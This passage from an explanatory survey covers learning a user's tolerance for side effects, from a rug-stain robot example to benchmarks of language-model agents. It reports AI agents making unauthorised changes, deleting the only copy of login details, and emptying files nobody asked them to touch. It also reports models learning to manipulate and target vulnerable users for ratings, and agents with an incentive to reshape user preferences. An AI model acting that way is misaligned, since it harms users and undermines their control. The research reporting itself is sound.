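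Harm can also rise smoothly, with each stain worse than the one before. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, describe an objective that counts task reward linearly and squares the side effects. For the rug, this gives

cost = minutes + λ × stains².

Here λ is in minutes per squared stain. At λ = 1, the costs are 26 for A, 19 for B′ and 20 for C. B′ is best for any λ between 8/15 and 2.

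Smith and colleagues prefer smooth curves partly because a designer may not know the right threshold in advance, and partly because people's concern may fade gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point. They also tested a curve on which losses grow exponentially and gains only logarithmically. In a task where an agent could drop and break the bottles it was delivering, the agent learned faster with this curve than with a threshold method.

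### Average outcomes and average utility

When chance affects the results, the agent can average the outcomes and then calculate the utility of that average (*scalarized expected returns*, or SER), or calculate the utility of each trip and then average those utilities (*expected scalarized returns*, or ESR). The two criteria give the same answer when utility is a weighted sum, but can give different answers when it is nonlinear.

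Suppose two policies each take 18 minutes. One always leaves one stain, and the other leaves none or two with equal probability. Both average one stain, so they are equally good under SER, whatever the utility function. Under ESR they can differ:

- A user who accepts at most one stain per trip finds the first policy always acceptable and the second unacceptable half the time.
- A user who minds squared stains, with λ = 1, has a cost of 19 under the first policy. Under the second, the cost is 18 or 22, which averages 20. This user is *risk-averse*, and would accept up to one extra minute per trip to avoid the variation.
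- A user who sends the rug to the cleaner after any stain, at a flat price equivalent to 5 minutes, has a cost of 23 under the first policy and an average of 20.5 under the second. This user prefers the variation.

The right criterion depends on how the user experiences the results. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival can make up for a late one, so the commuter's average punctuality matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each trip matters separately. They add that a patient who will have a treatment only once cares about that one outcome.

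The criterion also determines whether the robot should mix routes at random. Taking A one time in four and C otherwise is better than B′ for a user who limits the *average* number of stains to one, but unacceptable to a user who applies that limit to each trip, because A leaves four stains. Under SER, if random choices are allowed, the agent can do as well as possible for any user who prefers more of every objective by mixing policies that linear weights can find, though it still has to learn which mixture the user wants.

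### What each criterion requires of the agent

Under ESR, the agent may have to remember the harm it has already done. Suppose the robot first crosses a doormat, which it stains half the time, and then reaches the rug. Crossing the rug leaves one stain, and going around takes two minutes longer. If the user accepts one stain per trip, the robot should cross the rug only if it didn't stain the doormat. With a fixed λ, the earlier stain would not affect this choice.

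Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example. An agent first earns 4 points on one of two objectives, at random. It then chooses which objective gets another 4 points, and its utility is the lower of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first result always scores 4, while one that doesn't picks the wrong objective half the time and averages 2.

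They point out that while an agent with a fixed policy and a single reward normally doesn't need its reward signal after training, an agent that needs a running total does, a practical consequence that earlier research had overlooked. A robot trained in a laboratory with cameras that count stains would therefore also need a way to count them in the user's home.

The agent could instead use a model that predicts its rewards, but the predictions may differ from what actually happened. In the example, the model would predict the average first result, 2 points on each objective, which doesn't help the agent choose. Vamplew and Foale add an option that always gives 3 points on each objective. An agent that can see its rewards should ignore this option because it can score 4, but an agent that will have only predictions should take it, because 3 is better than an average of 2. They therefore recommend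 using the predictions during training if the real rewards won't be available later.

Under SER, whether route A is a good choice today depends on how often the robot takes C on other days. The agent therefore can't judge each action separately and has to optimize its whole pattern of behaviour.

Tercan and Prabhu found that versions of Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each action in each situation, often performed very poorly with thresholds. The right action depends on what has already happened, which the stored values don't record. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy directly, improving the most important objective that is still short of its threshold, in a direction chosen to protect the more important ones.

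### Learning the shape from comparisons

So far the agent has known the form of the user's utility function. If it doesn't, it can learn one from comparisons with a Gaussian process, the flexible model in the extension of interactive Thompson sampling. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, use one as follows:

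1. For every possible outcome, the agent keeps an estimate of its utility and a measure of uncertainty. Similar outcomes have similar utilities.
2. The user compares two outcomes. The agent raises its estimate for the preferred one and lowers it for the other, allowing for some random error in the answer. Estimates for nearby outcomes move too.
3. The agent picks the next outcome to ask about by calculating how much it could be expected to improve on the best one so far. This favours outcomes that look good or are very uncertain.

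If the user prefers B′ to both A and C, the model gives B′ the highest utility, so there is no contradiction.

The agent can also assume that utility is *monotonic*, meaning that an improvement on one objective never makes the user worse off if the others stay the same. It can then infer, without asking the user, that 17 minutes and one stain is better than B′. A Gaussian process can't enforce this rule exactly, so Zintgraf and colleagues approximate it in two ways. They add imaginary comparisons in which every outcome ranks below an ideal one and above a worst possible one. They also start from a linear utility function with equal weights, which the user's answers then modify.

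In simulations with five objectives, both additions helped. The linear starting point gave good results early, but keeping it throughout eventually did worse than starting with no assumption. The best combination dropped the linear start after five questions and kept the imaginary comparisons. Asking users to insert each new outcome into a ranking worked better than asking for separate comparisons, especially when the answers were noisy.

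The advantage of ranking was less clear with people. Fifty people spent one minute on each method, judging job offers by a written description of what to prefer. They answered about 15 comparisons or 8 to 10 ranking questions, and the two methods led to about equally good jobs. Most people preferred ranking, although slightly more found ranking too much effort than found comparisons too much effort.

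Two traffic experts in Amsterdam then used the system with their own preferences. They chose among 75 ways of controlling traffic in a busy area, which differed on 11 measures of delays and queues. The experts stopped after 20 and 22 questions when comparing options, and after 8 and 12 when ranking them. They reached the same choice by ranking but different choices by comparison. This test shows that the method is usable, but not that it found the best option, because there were only two users and no independent measure of what they wanted.

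### Learning the shape while acting

Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested their extension of interactive Thompson sampling more widely in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*. The agent had to learn the outcomes of 20 options and the user's utility function at the same time. After 1,500 trials with two objectives, its total regret was only 5.8% higher than that of an agent that knew the utility function from the start.

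The agent learned more slowly with fewer answers, but it still learned. When the simulated user took a break of at least 20 trials after each answer, the agent asked 45% as many questions, and its regret after 500 trials was 39% higher than the fully informed agent's. Random errors of up to 10% of the best option's utility had little effect. At 20%, a run of wrong answers sometimes led the agent to abandon the best option. The gap in regret between the learning agent and the fully informed one also widened with four or six objectives, because the learning agent had a more complicated function to learn.

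The questions were about average outcomes, so the method learns the user's utility for averages. It can't show that a user would rather have one stain every time than an equal chance of none or two. To learn this, the agent would have to ask about the range of possible results.

The timing of questions also matters, because early ones may be about options whose outcomes the agent has barely measured. Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024), in *Interactively Learning the User's Utility*, gave an agent a fixed number of questions and let it plan when to ask them. This agent was significantly more likely to find the best option than agents that asked at regular intervals.

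### Several timescales at once

A user may care about both single trips and long-run averages. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) handles both with one function that gives the utility of each run and another that combines the averages of those utilities. Its algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to cause more side effects to learn.

The method rewards each action by how much it changes the utility of the run so far. With squared stains and λ = 1, the penalty is 1 minute for the first stain, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and 7 for the fourth. These add up to 16, the correct total. A standard single-reward algorithm can then optimize ESR if the agent keeps a running count of stains. To handle averages across runs, Kim and colleagues optimize how often the agent takes each action in each situation, instead of judging actions one by one.

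In one simulation, a taxi had to treat two groups of passengers fairly. It served both groups in every run under ESR, but only one randomly chosen group per run under SER, so it was fair only on average. A setting between the two criteria produced a mixture of these behaviours. In a maze with three objectives, SER gave higher average rewards but much more variation between runs.

Harm can also depend on what happens in a single moment. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hard car collision can injure someone, while many light bumps don't add up to the same injury. The researchers simulated a monthly work schedule for three employees handling toxic substances, with limits on daily exposure, monthly exposure and average exposure over many months.

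Each criterion led to a different schedule. Optimizing for each month rotated the workers and kept everyone near the monthly limit, but sometimes exceeded the daily one. Optimizing for the long-run average protected the two most experienced workers by exposing the least experienced one more. Optimizing for each day mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. Combining all three criteria exposed the least experienced worker even more than the long-run average did.

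Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection. The result also depends on their utility function, which adds up S-shaped curves for the three workers. Once one worker is far above the limit, further exposure barely lowers that worker's utility, so the total can improve if that worker takes on some of the others' exposure. A flexible utility function with the wrong shape can therefore produce a worse injustice than a simple one. Neither 2026 method learns that shape from the user.

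### The case for keeping a linear model

A weighted sum is sometimes correct. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods with market prices, where a collection's value is the sum of each good's price times its quantity. Even when each stain does more harm than the last, a single λ may be accurate enough if the available routes differ by only one stain.

A linear model also generalizes further from little feedback. A robot that has learned λ on trips of 10 to 20 minutes can apply it to a choice between 40 and 45 minutes. A Gaussian process gives little information about outcomes far from those the user has compared. The linear model makes a prediction there, which could be wrong, but further corrections can test it.

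Using the wrong form may not do much harm, either. The user who accepts one stain would lose only two minutes per trip if the robot always took route C. Most of the harm comes from the robot's repeated returns to route A. In *Single Interaction Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022), a method that assumed one form of utility function still gave a significant, though smaller, benefit when the true form was different.

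Smith and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the designer fixes the general shape and the agent learns only its parameters. Often the designer only has to add a feature. If the feature is the square of the number of stains, a single correction from A to B′ lowers it by 15. With a step size of 0.05, λ rises from zero to 0.75, and the robot takes B′ from then on. A threshold can also be a feature. If the robot records only whether a trip left more than one stain, B′ is best for any λ above 8 minutes.

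The robot could start with a plain count of stains and add one of these features when the user answers consistently for each pair of routes but no single λ fits all the answers. Each new feature adds a weight to learn, and features based on a trip's total still require the robot to count stains as it goes.

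## What if the user's tolerance changes?

Suppose the rug robot has taken route B for months, and a user with λ = 3 has been content with it. Then the user sends it by route C, which makes sense only if λ is above 6. Most methods for learning weights would average this correction with the user's earlier behavior, because they assume that λ never changes. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* makes this assumption and leaves changing preferences to future work. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) warns that multi-objective reinforcement learning breaks down when the weights shift during use. A weight-conditioned policy can act on a new λ at once, but the robot must first detect the change.

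### Four explanations for one correction

| Explanation | Example | Feedback that would reveal it | What to do with old feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed preference | A baby now crawls on the rug | The user keeps choosing C, but says B was fine last month | Stop relying on it for this rug |
| Changed context | Guests are coming | The user accepts B again after the guests leave | Keep it for days without guests |
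| The user has learned what they want | The user has just scrubbed out a stain for the first time | The user keeps choosing C, and says B was never worth it | Stop relying on it for any rug |
| Noise | The user pressed the wrong button | The user accepts B next time | Keep it |

Repeated corrections help distinguish a change in tolerance from noise. If β is 0.5, a user with λ = 3 picks C over B 18% of the time, and a user with λ = 8 does so 73% of the time. One such correction is therefore only four times as likely after λ rises from 3 to 8 as before, but three in a row are 64 times as likely.

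The robot needs feedback from several settings, and a record of how they differed, to recognize a changed context. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that derives its weight vector from the user's preferences and its current surroundings. λ can then be 8 with guests and 3 without them, although the user hasn't changed. But the robot can't observe every relevant context. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger alters people's impatience, and few robots have a feature for the user's hunger.

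A user whose tolerance has changed and one who has learned will make the same choices from now on, so the robot has to ask about the past to tell them apart. But Kanwal and Tran point out that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm preference before. A robot that keeps asking the same question may therefore help create the steady λ it then measures.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a system that sorts such cases for a language-model assistant. In its example, a user who liked detailed explanations asks for short ones. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in daily meetings, or may be sarcastic about a long answer. The system can keep its old belief about the user, add a new one, limit the old one to a context, replace it, set the new claim aside until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. It asks when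 it is too unsure which of these to do, and the researchers set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. When simulated users switched contexts, limiting the old belief was usually correct. The system did so in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for a system that overwrote any belief the user contradicted.

People's preferences sometimes change a lot, though most events don't cause large changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also gave language models conversations that mentioned a life event but did not state the new preference. Adding one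 sentence that stated the preference raised the accuracy of two recent models by 11 and 22 percentage points, so asking the user directly may be worth the interruption.

### Discounting old feedback

The robot can also track a changing λ without explaining the change, by giving older feedback less weight. With a factor of 0.9 per correction, the latest correction has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot has an effective memory of about ten corrections.

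A short memory reduces *lag*, the delay in following a real change, but increases *jitter*, the random movement of the estimate when nothing has changed. Suppose each answer gives an estimate of λ with a standard error of 2, and the robot takes the discounted average of these estimates. If λ jumps from 3 to 8 after a long stable period, the average after n new answers is about 8 − 5 × factorⁿ. The robot switches to route C when the average passes 6.

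| Factor | Effective memory | New answers before the switch | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 92 | 0.1 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, a robot whose user still has λ = 3 would take the wrong route about 8% of the time because of jitter. With no discounting, a robot that had collected 100 old answers would need 151 new ones before it switched.

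Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to comparisons of language-model responses, and split the error into a learning part and a tracking part that correspond to jitter and lag. They prove a limit on regret for

factor = 1 − √(B / (d × T)),

where B limits the total change in the weights, d is the number of weights and T is the number of time steps. With one weight and 100 steps, the factor is 0.9 if B is 1 and 0.8 if B is 4. Faster drift calls for faster forgetting, but the designer has to know B in advance.

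In tests with artificial drift, their method was over 10 percentage points more accurate than a standard one when preferences changed gradually, and up to 20 points more accurate when they changed suddenly. The standard method treated outdated comparisons as noise. The two did equally well when preferences stayed the same. A third method, which used only a window of recent comparisons, reached similar accuracy in a small synthetic test but took longer to train.

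A single factor may not suit every preference. In Hossain and colleagues' system, lasting beliefs lose half their weight in about ten weeks, beliefs about a particular context in a week, and passing goals in a day and a half. When the system learned these rates itself, they converged on a single value, and the system followed fewer real changes. A simpler system that favoured recent statements followed 86% of real changes but also accepted 41% of statements that should have changed nothing. The full system followed 84% of real changes and accepted only 9% of those statements.

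### Detecting a change

*Change detection* is the main alternative. The robot gives all feedback full weight until new feedback no longer fits the earlier feedback, then starts again. Suppose it assigns a 2% probability to λ having just risen from 3 to 8. With β at 0.5, one correction from B to C raises that probability to 8%, a second to 25%, a third to 57% and a fourth to 84%. If the robot has information about a recent event in the user's life and so starts from 17.5%, two corrections raise the probability to 77%.

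This gives the robot a long memory in quiet periods and a quick response to sudden changes. It works less well when λ rises slightly each week, because no single correction looks out of place. A false alarm also does more harm than jitter, since the robot throws away good evidence. Saving the old estimate would help with temporary changes, such as the visit from guests.

### An experiment in which preferences shift

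Corrections reveal a change after the robot has acted, and questions could in principle reveal it beforehand. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, compared the two using language-model agents that kept written notes on each user. The experiment had four phases:

1. The agent starts with no notes and learns each user's preferences from feedback.
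2. It handles new tasks for the same users without feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent repeats the tasks from phase 1 with feedback.
4. It handles new tasks under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

The experiment used two simulated domains. In the first, a household or office robot had to fetch the right item or put one in the right place for 40 users, with 30 tasks per user in each phase. In the second, an agent shopped for 20 users, with 45 tasks each, and had to choose one of three products or none. Some agents could ask a question before acting, some received feedback after a mistake, and some had both. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each type of agent got right.

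| Agent | Robot, phase 2 | Robot, phase 4 | Shopping, phase 2 | Shopping, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Feedback after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | **70.5** | **68.8** | **41.3** | **70.3** |

Asking questions prevented many early mistakes because the agent asked when it had no note about something, such as a user's favourite drink. After the user's preferences changed, the agent didn't ask because it already had a note, even though the note was now wrong. In the robot domain, the agent that could only ask questions ended up doing worse than one with no notes at all. Feedback after a mistake corrected the outdated notes because it didn't depend on the agent being uncertain.

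Liang and colleagues also prove that if preferences change at most K times, an agent that updates after its first mistake following each change makes a number of mistakes proportional to K. Without feedback after acting, mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The proof lets the agent ask only when it is unsure, so an agent without this feedback might still notice a change if it occasionally checked a confident belief. The proof also assumes that feedback reveals the right action, but a correction gives only a lower or upper limit on λ, so learning a new λ can take longer.

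Language models played the users, but a fixed rule judged the purchases. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran one experiment on both 530 people and simulated versions of them. The simulations ranked the systems correctly overall but predicted individual judgements poorly. The order of the agents in the table is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### Holding the rate of violations steady

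Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the robot's caution without estimating what the user wants. The designer chooses a loss between 0 and 1 and a target for its average. If a higher λ means more caution, the robot updates λ after each run as follows:

λ ← λ + η × (loss − target).

Suppose the loss is 1 for a trip that leaves more than one stain (a violation) and 0 for any other trip. With η = 0.5 and a target of 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.45 and any other trip lowers it by 0.05, so nine trips without a violation cancel one violation.

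Adding up the updates over T runs gives

average loss = target + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × T).

If λ can't rise without limit, the second term can't stay far above zero as T grows. The proof therefore needs a safe value, λₛ. Whenever λ stays at or above λₛ for K runs in a row, the average loss over those runs must be no higher than the target. If λ also starts no higher than λₛ + η, then from run K onwards

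average loss ≤ target + ((λₛ − starting λ) / η + K) / T.

The theorem holds without a model of the environment, even if the environment changes at any time or works against the robot. But a safe value doesn't always exist. For example, a robot in a narrow corridor may hit someone no matter how cautious it is.

In the rug example, any λ just above 4/3 is safe, because the robot then takes B or C. Starting from zero, the robot takes route A three times, which raises λ to 1.35. It then takes B once, and λ falls to 1.30. From there, the robot repeats a cycle of one trip by A and nine by B. In 100 trips it commits 13 violations, which is within the theorem's upper bound of 13.7.

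The robot could have avoided violations by always taking B, but the rule keeps lowering λ until another violation occurs. The loss also doesn't depend on how many minutes the user would give up, so λ settles between 1.30 and 1.75 for every user, and a user with λ = 8 never gets route C.

The loss could instead record whether the user complains about stains. The robot would then be more cautious with a less tolerant user and would adapt if the user's tolerance changed. But it would aim for complaints on one trip in ten, and it still wouldn't learn how much delay the user would accept to avoid a stain.

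Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The rule adjusted the weight on keeping away from people, with a target distance of 2 metres. At the three highest step sizes, the robot arrived in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, but with a smaller step size it hit someone. With the weight fixed at zero, it took under 9 seconds and also hit someone, and with a very cautious fixed setting it never arrived. The rule replaces hand tuning of λ with a choice of step size, but the researchers note that it doesn't guarantee how well the robot does its task.

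### When the agent changes the user

People can get used to stains. Suppose that after ten trips by route A, the user's λ falls permanently from 3 to 1. Each of those ten trips has a cost of 22, and each later one has a cost of 14. Over T trips, always taking A costs 220 + 14(T − 10), while always taking B costs 17T, so A has the lower total when T is at least 27. A robot that plans that far ahead, and scores each trip by the user's λ at the time, does best by always taking A, because the first ten trips make the user more tolerant of stains.

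*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proves a similar result for a simpler case, in which one action permanently changes the user's preferences. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best possible average without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Shortening the planning horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence the user. Clickbait, for example, brings the most reward immediately but erodes trust later, so only an agent with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

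The robot's choice depends on which λ counts, the user's λ before the stains or after them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table shows each answer applied to 100 trips, assuming only the robot's behaviour can change λ.

| How the robot scores a plan | Route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By λ at the time of each trip | A | Rewards influence |
| By λ at the end | A | Ignores all earlier objections |
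| By λ at the start | B | Resists later changes of mind |
| By λ as it would have been without the robot | B | Gives up on helping the user's views improve |
| By λ at the time, with no influence allowed | B | May leave little the robot can do |
| By current λ, for the next trip only | B | Can still reward influence, as with clickbait |
| By a λ chosen as the correct one | A or B | Someone has to choose it |
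| Must be no worse than inaction for any λ | A or B | Often allows only inaction |

In the last row, both routes are better at any λ than leaving the user to move the box by hand (24 minutes and five stains), so we can't use this rule to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. They also show that we can't determine mathematically which influence is acceptable. The user may have learned that stains wash out easily, or may have given up complaining. λ is 1 in both cases, but most people would call only the first an improvement.

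A robot that only updates λ after corrections and takes the best route for its estimate has no incentive to change the user's tolerance, but it can still do so by accident. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeated choices may reflect what a system has already shown people rather than an independent preference. If the user tires of correcting the robot and the robot takes their silence as approval, its estimate of λ falls, it leaves more stains, and the user gets more used to them. Discounting older evidence makes this worse, because the evidence from before the robot had any influence fades first.

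Training on user feedback can also directly reward a model for influencing users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users for better ratings, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they learned to target those users. Kirk and colleagues trained models on real people's ratings. These models became more flattering and more inclined to form a relationship with the user, traits that people rewarded in short conversations. Neither experiment measured whether users' preferences changed afterwards.

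Kanwal and Tran argue that any system people use regularly will shape what they want, so designers should manage that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Among other things, they want people to endorse, on reflection, any changes in their preferences. To support this, the rug robot would keep the user's early corrections on record even after they stop affecting the route. When its estimate of λ falls far, the robot could show the user those corrections and ask whether they still agree with them.

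## Does this work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a computer's command line. Its side effects include messages, edits and deletions that the user didn't ask for. In 2026, three groups of researchers measured how often these agents do more than the user wanted.

### Tasks completed with side effects

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program compares this list with the changes the agent made, and separately checks whether the agent achieved the goal. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and some agents also comment on a linked support ticket. Other requests are ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward an email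 from Alice, but two of her emails fit the description. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases.

Across 11 models, the agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. They made such changes in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests and 8.4% of the rest. In half of the runs with unauthorised changes, people outside the organisation could see at least one of the changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal about 88% of the time, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

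*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects coding tasks that agents complete correctly while causing harm. A language model slightly reworded ordinary command-line tasks, without requesting any harm, and wrote a test to detect the harm it expected. The researchers kept a task only if a weaker agent had completed it and caused the harm. In one example, the agent had to write a script that appends one file to another and still works when run twice. The agent did this by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change.

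Four stronger agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks in the final benchmark, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. The researchers selected tasks that had already led to harm, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Human reviewers also judged 4 of 25 sampled tasks invalid.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding-agent products with six models on 500 harmless requests. When asked to tidy a folder, three of the four products deleted the only copy of important login details. The choice of product mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average (75%, compared with 70%), although this excludes its runs that timed out. In a sample of 50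 runs, human reviewers confirmed about three quarters of the cases the automatic judge had flagged, so the judge was somewhat too strict.

In 76 scenarios, removing a paragraph that told the agent what it was allowed to do raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1% with one model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In the larger benchmark, where other features of the request also varied, the difference for the first model was only 2.6 percentage points.

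Newer models have since replaced many of those in the three studies, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

### Unauthorised acts and acceptable costs

If λ is finite, a large enough gain would justify deleting someone's only copy of their login details. An agent should instead treat such acts as forbidden unless the user permits them, as Zhang and colleagues' robot did with locked features. λ is useful for choices within those limits, such as how long the agent may take, how many files it may edit to fix a bug, and how often it may interrupt the user.

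The limits are often unclear. Three people judged 106 possible changes in SABench without seeing the program's verdicts, and they reached no clear majority on 28. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of the other 78.

An agent that is unsure can ask, but asking also has a downside. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two extra instructions on 115 of the tasks. One told the agent to list its planned changes before making them. The other told it to stop and ask before making a change that outsiders could see or that affected something the user hadn't named. The table shows the results as numbers of tasks, converted from the published percentages.

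| Extra instruction | Goals achieved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks with unauthorised changes, GPT-5.4 | Goals achieved, Qwen 3.5 Plus | Tasks with unauthorised changes, Qwen 3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 21 | 112 | 28 |
| List changes first | 105 | 15 | 110 | 15 |
| Ask first | 91 | 6 | 97 | 8 |

Here λ is the number of achieved goals needed to offset one task with unauthorised changes. For GPT-5.4, listing changes results in 5 fewer achieved goals and 6 fewer such tasks, so it is worthwhile when λ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Asking first reduces achieved goals by a further 14 and such tasks by a further 9, so it is best when λ is above 1.56. For Qwen 3.5 Plus, the two thresholds are 0.15 and 1.86.

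This λ can help someone decide how cautious an agent should be, but it doesn't justify making a change the agent knows the user has forbidden. The thresholds are also rough. The effect of listing changes was not statistically significant for GPT-5.4, and nobody answered the agents' questions. A real user would often say yes and let the agent finish, so asking would probably leave fewer tasks unfinished than the table shows.

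Some models ask too many questions even without extra instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes (5.5% of runs), but it asked unnecessary questions most often, on 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks.

### Corrections as written rules

The basic correction rule for robots changes a number, but coding agents usually store what users tell them as text. Developers write standing instructions in a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. Some agents also keep their own notes about the user's preferences.

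An agent may not follow a correction even when it has the text available. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 142 corrections from one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They turned 19 of these into test tasks containing 29 preferences and tested six models on them. The agents followed 32% of the preferences without any record of them, 43% with a memory system that retrieved similar past corrections, and 55% with a full list of rules. They followed 70% when the researchers specified where each relevant rule applied and gave each one a test that could check the agent's work.

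TellOnce creates such rules and tests automatically. Suppose a developer says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." The system handles this as follows:

1. A language model decides whether the message contains a lasting correction. For example, "be detailed this time" is a temporary exception, while "from now on, be more detailed" is a lasting change.
2. It works out what the user wants, where the rule applies and what the exceptions are, and supports this with quotations from the user's message. If the meaning or scope is unclear, it doesn't create a rule.
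3. It compares the result with the existing rules, then adds, revises or replaces a rule as necessary. It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
4. It writes a check and tries it on three to nine invented examples. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers, and the check comes into use only if all the results agree. A short program can check a word limit, but most rules need a language model to judge them.
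5. In later tasks, it gives the agent the relevant rules and checks its actions, files and replies. It can block an action or ask for a revision, up to three times per user message.

In the main tests, three simulated users corrected agents on one set of tasks. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. On ClawArena, one of two benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Luna with the rules and checks broke at least one preference in 34.7% of rounds, compared with 73.6% for the best competing memory system and 99.8% with no memory. When the same model received the relevant rules as text without the checks, the figure was 49.8%, so the checks reduced violations beyond what the text alone achieved.

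TellOnce's results depended on the model and the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke a preference in 68.8% of ClawArena rounds, while all three models did so in 13% to 15% of travel-planning cases. Task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. TellOnce also used extra computation, and the researchers didn't equalize computation across methods.

A TellOnce rule has a scope, but it doesn't include how much benefit would justify an exception. Suppose a developer tells an agent not to add outside software packages to a project. The developer may mean that saving ten minutes doesn't justify adding one, though saving a week would. The rule forbids adding a package in either case until the developer states an exception.

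### Learning when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype coding agent that combines written rules with numerical weights. A developer can forbid edits to a folder, and the agent enforces this whatever the language model proposes. Softer advice, such as to reuse existing code, goes into the model's prompt. For other actions, the agent calculates a score that reflects how likely the developer is to approve. The score is based on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has refused similar actions.

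The score comes from logistic regression, so the log-odds of approval are a weighted sum of the features, much as in the noisy-choice model. The standard update after each decision is

new weights = old weights + step size × (decision − predicted probability) × features,

where the decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. If the predicted probability of approval is 90%, an approval multiplies the features by 0.1 and a refusal multiplies them by −0.9. A decision that Hedwig expected therefore changes the weights very little. The basic correction rule has no such adjustment.

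In a demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently when the score was above 0.90. Between 0.20 and 0.90 it went ahead but listed the action for later review, and below 0.20 it asked first. These cut-offs imply an exchange rate. Suppose an interruption costs the developer c, an unwanted change costs h, and p is the probability of approval. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × h > c.

If the score is a reliable probability, a cut-off of 0.20 makes sense only when an interruption is 80% as bad as an unwanted change. That may be reasonable if the developer can easily undo the change after reviewing it, but not if the change deletes data. Hedwig takes account of a developer's apparent wish for fewer interruptions, but it doesn't estimate how bad an interruption or an unwanted change would be.

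Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. They trained it on 20 invented decisions, repeated three times, by either a cautious developer or a permissive one. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes and the permissive developer none.

For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times and covered all four changes. Claude Code, with similar preferences in an instruction file, asked twice and missed two changes it had been instructed to raise. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The comparison used only one run per condition and no real developers.

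The researchers surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Rules and weights compared

| | Written rules | Numerical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Can name a project, a file or an exception | Apply to every case with the same features |
| Conflicts | Need an order of priority or a further rule | The weighted sum settles them |
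| Uncertainty | Usually either in force or not | A probability distribution can express it |
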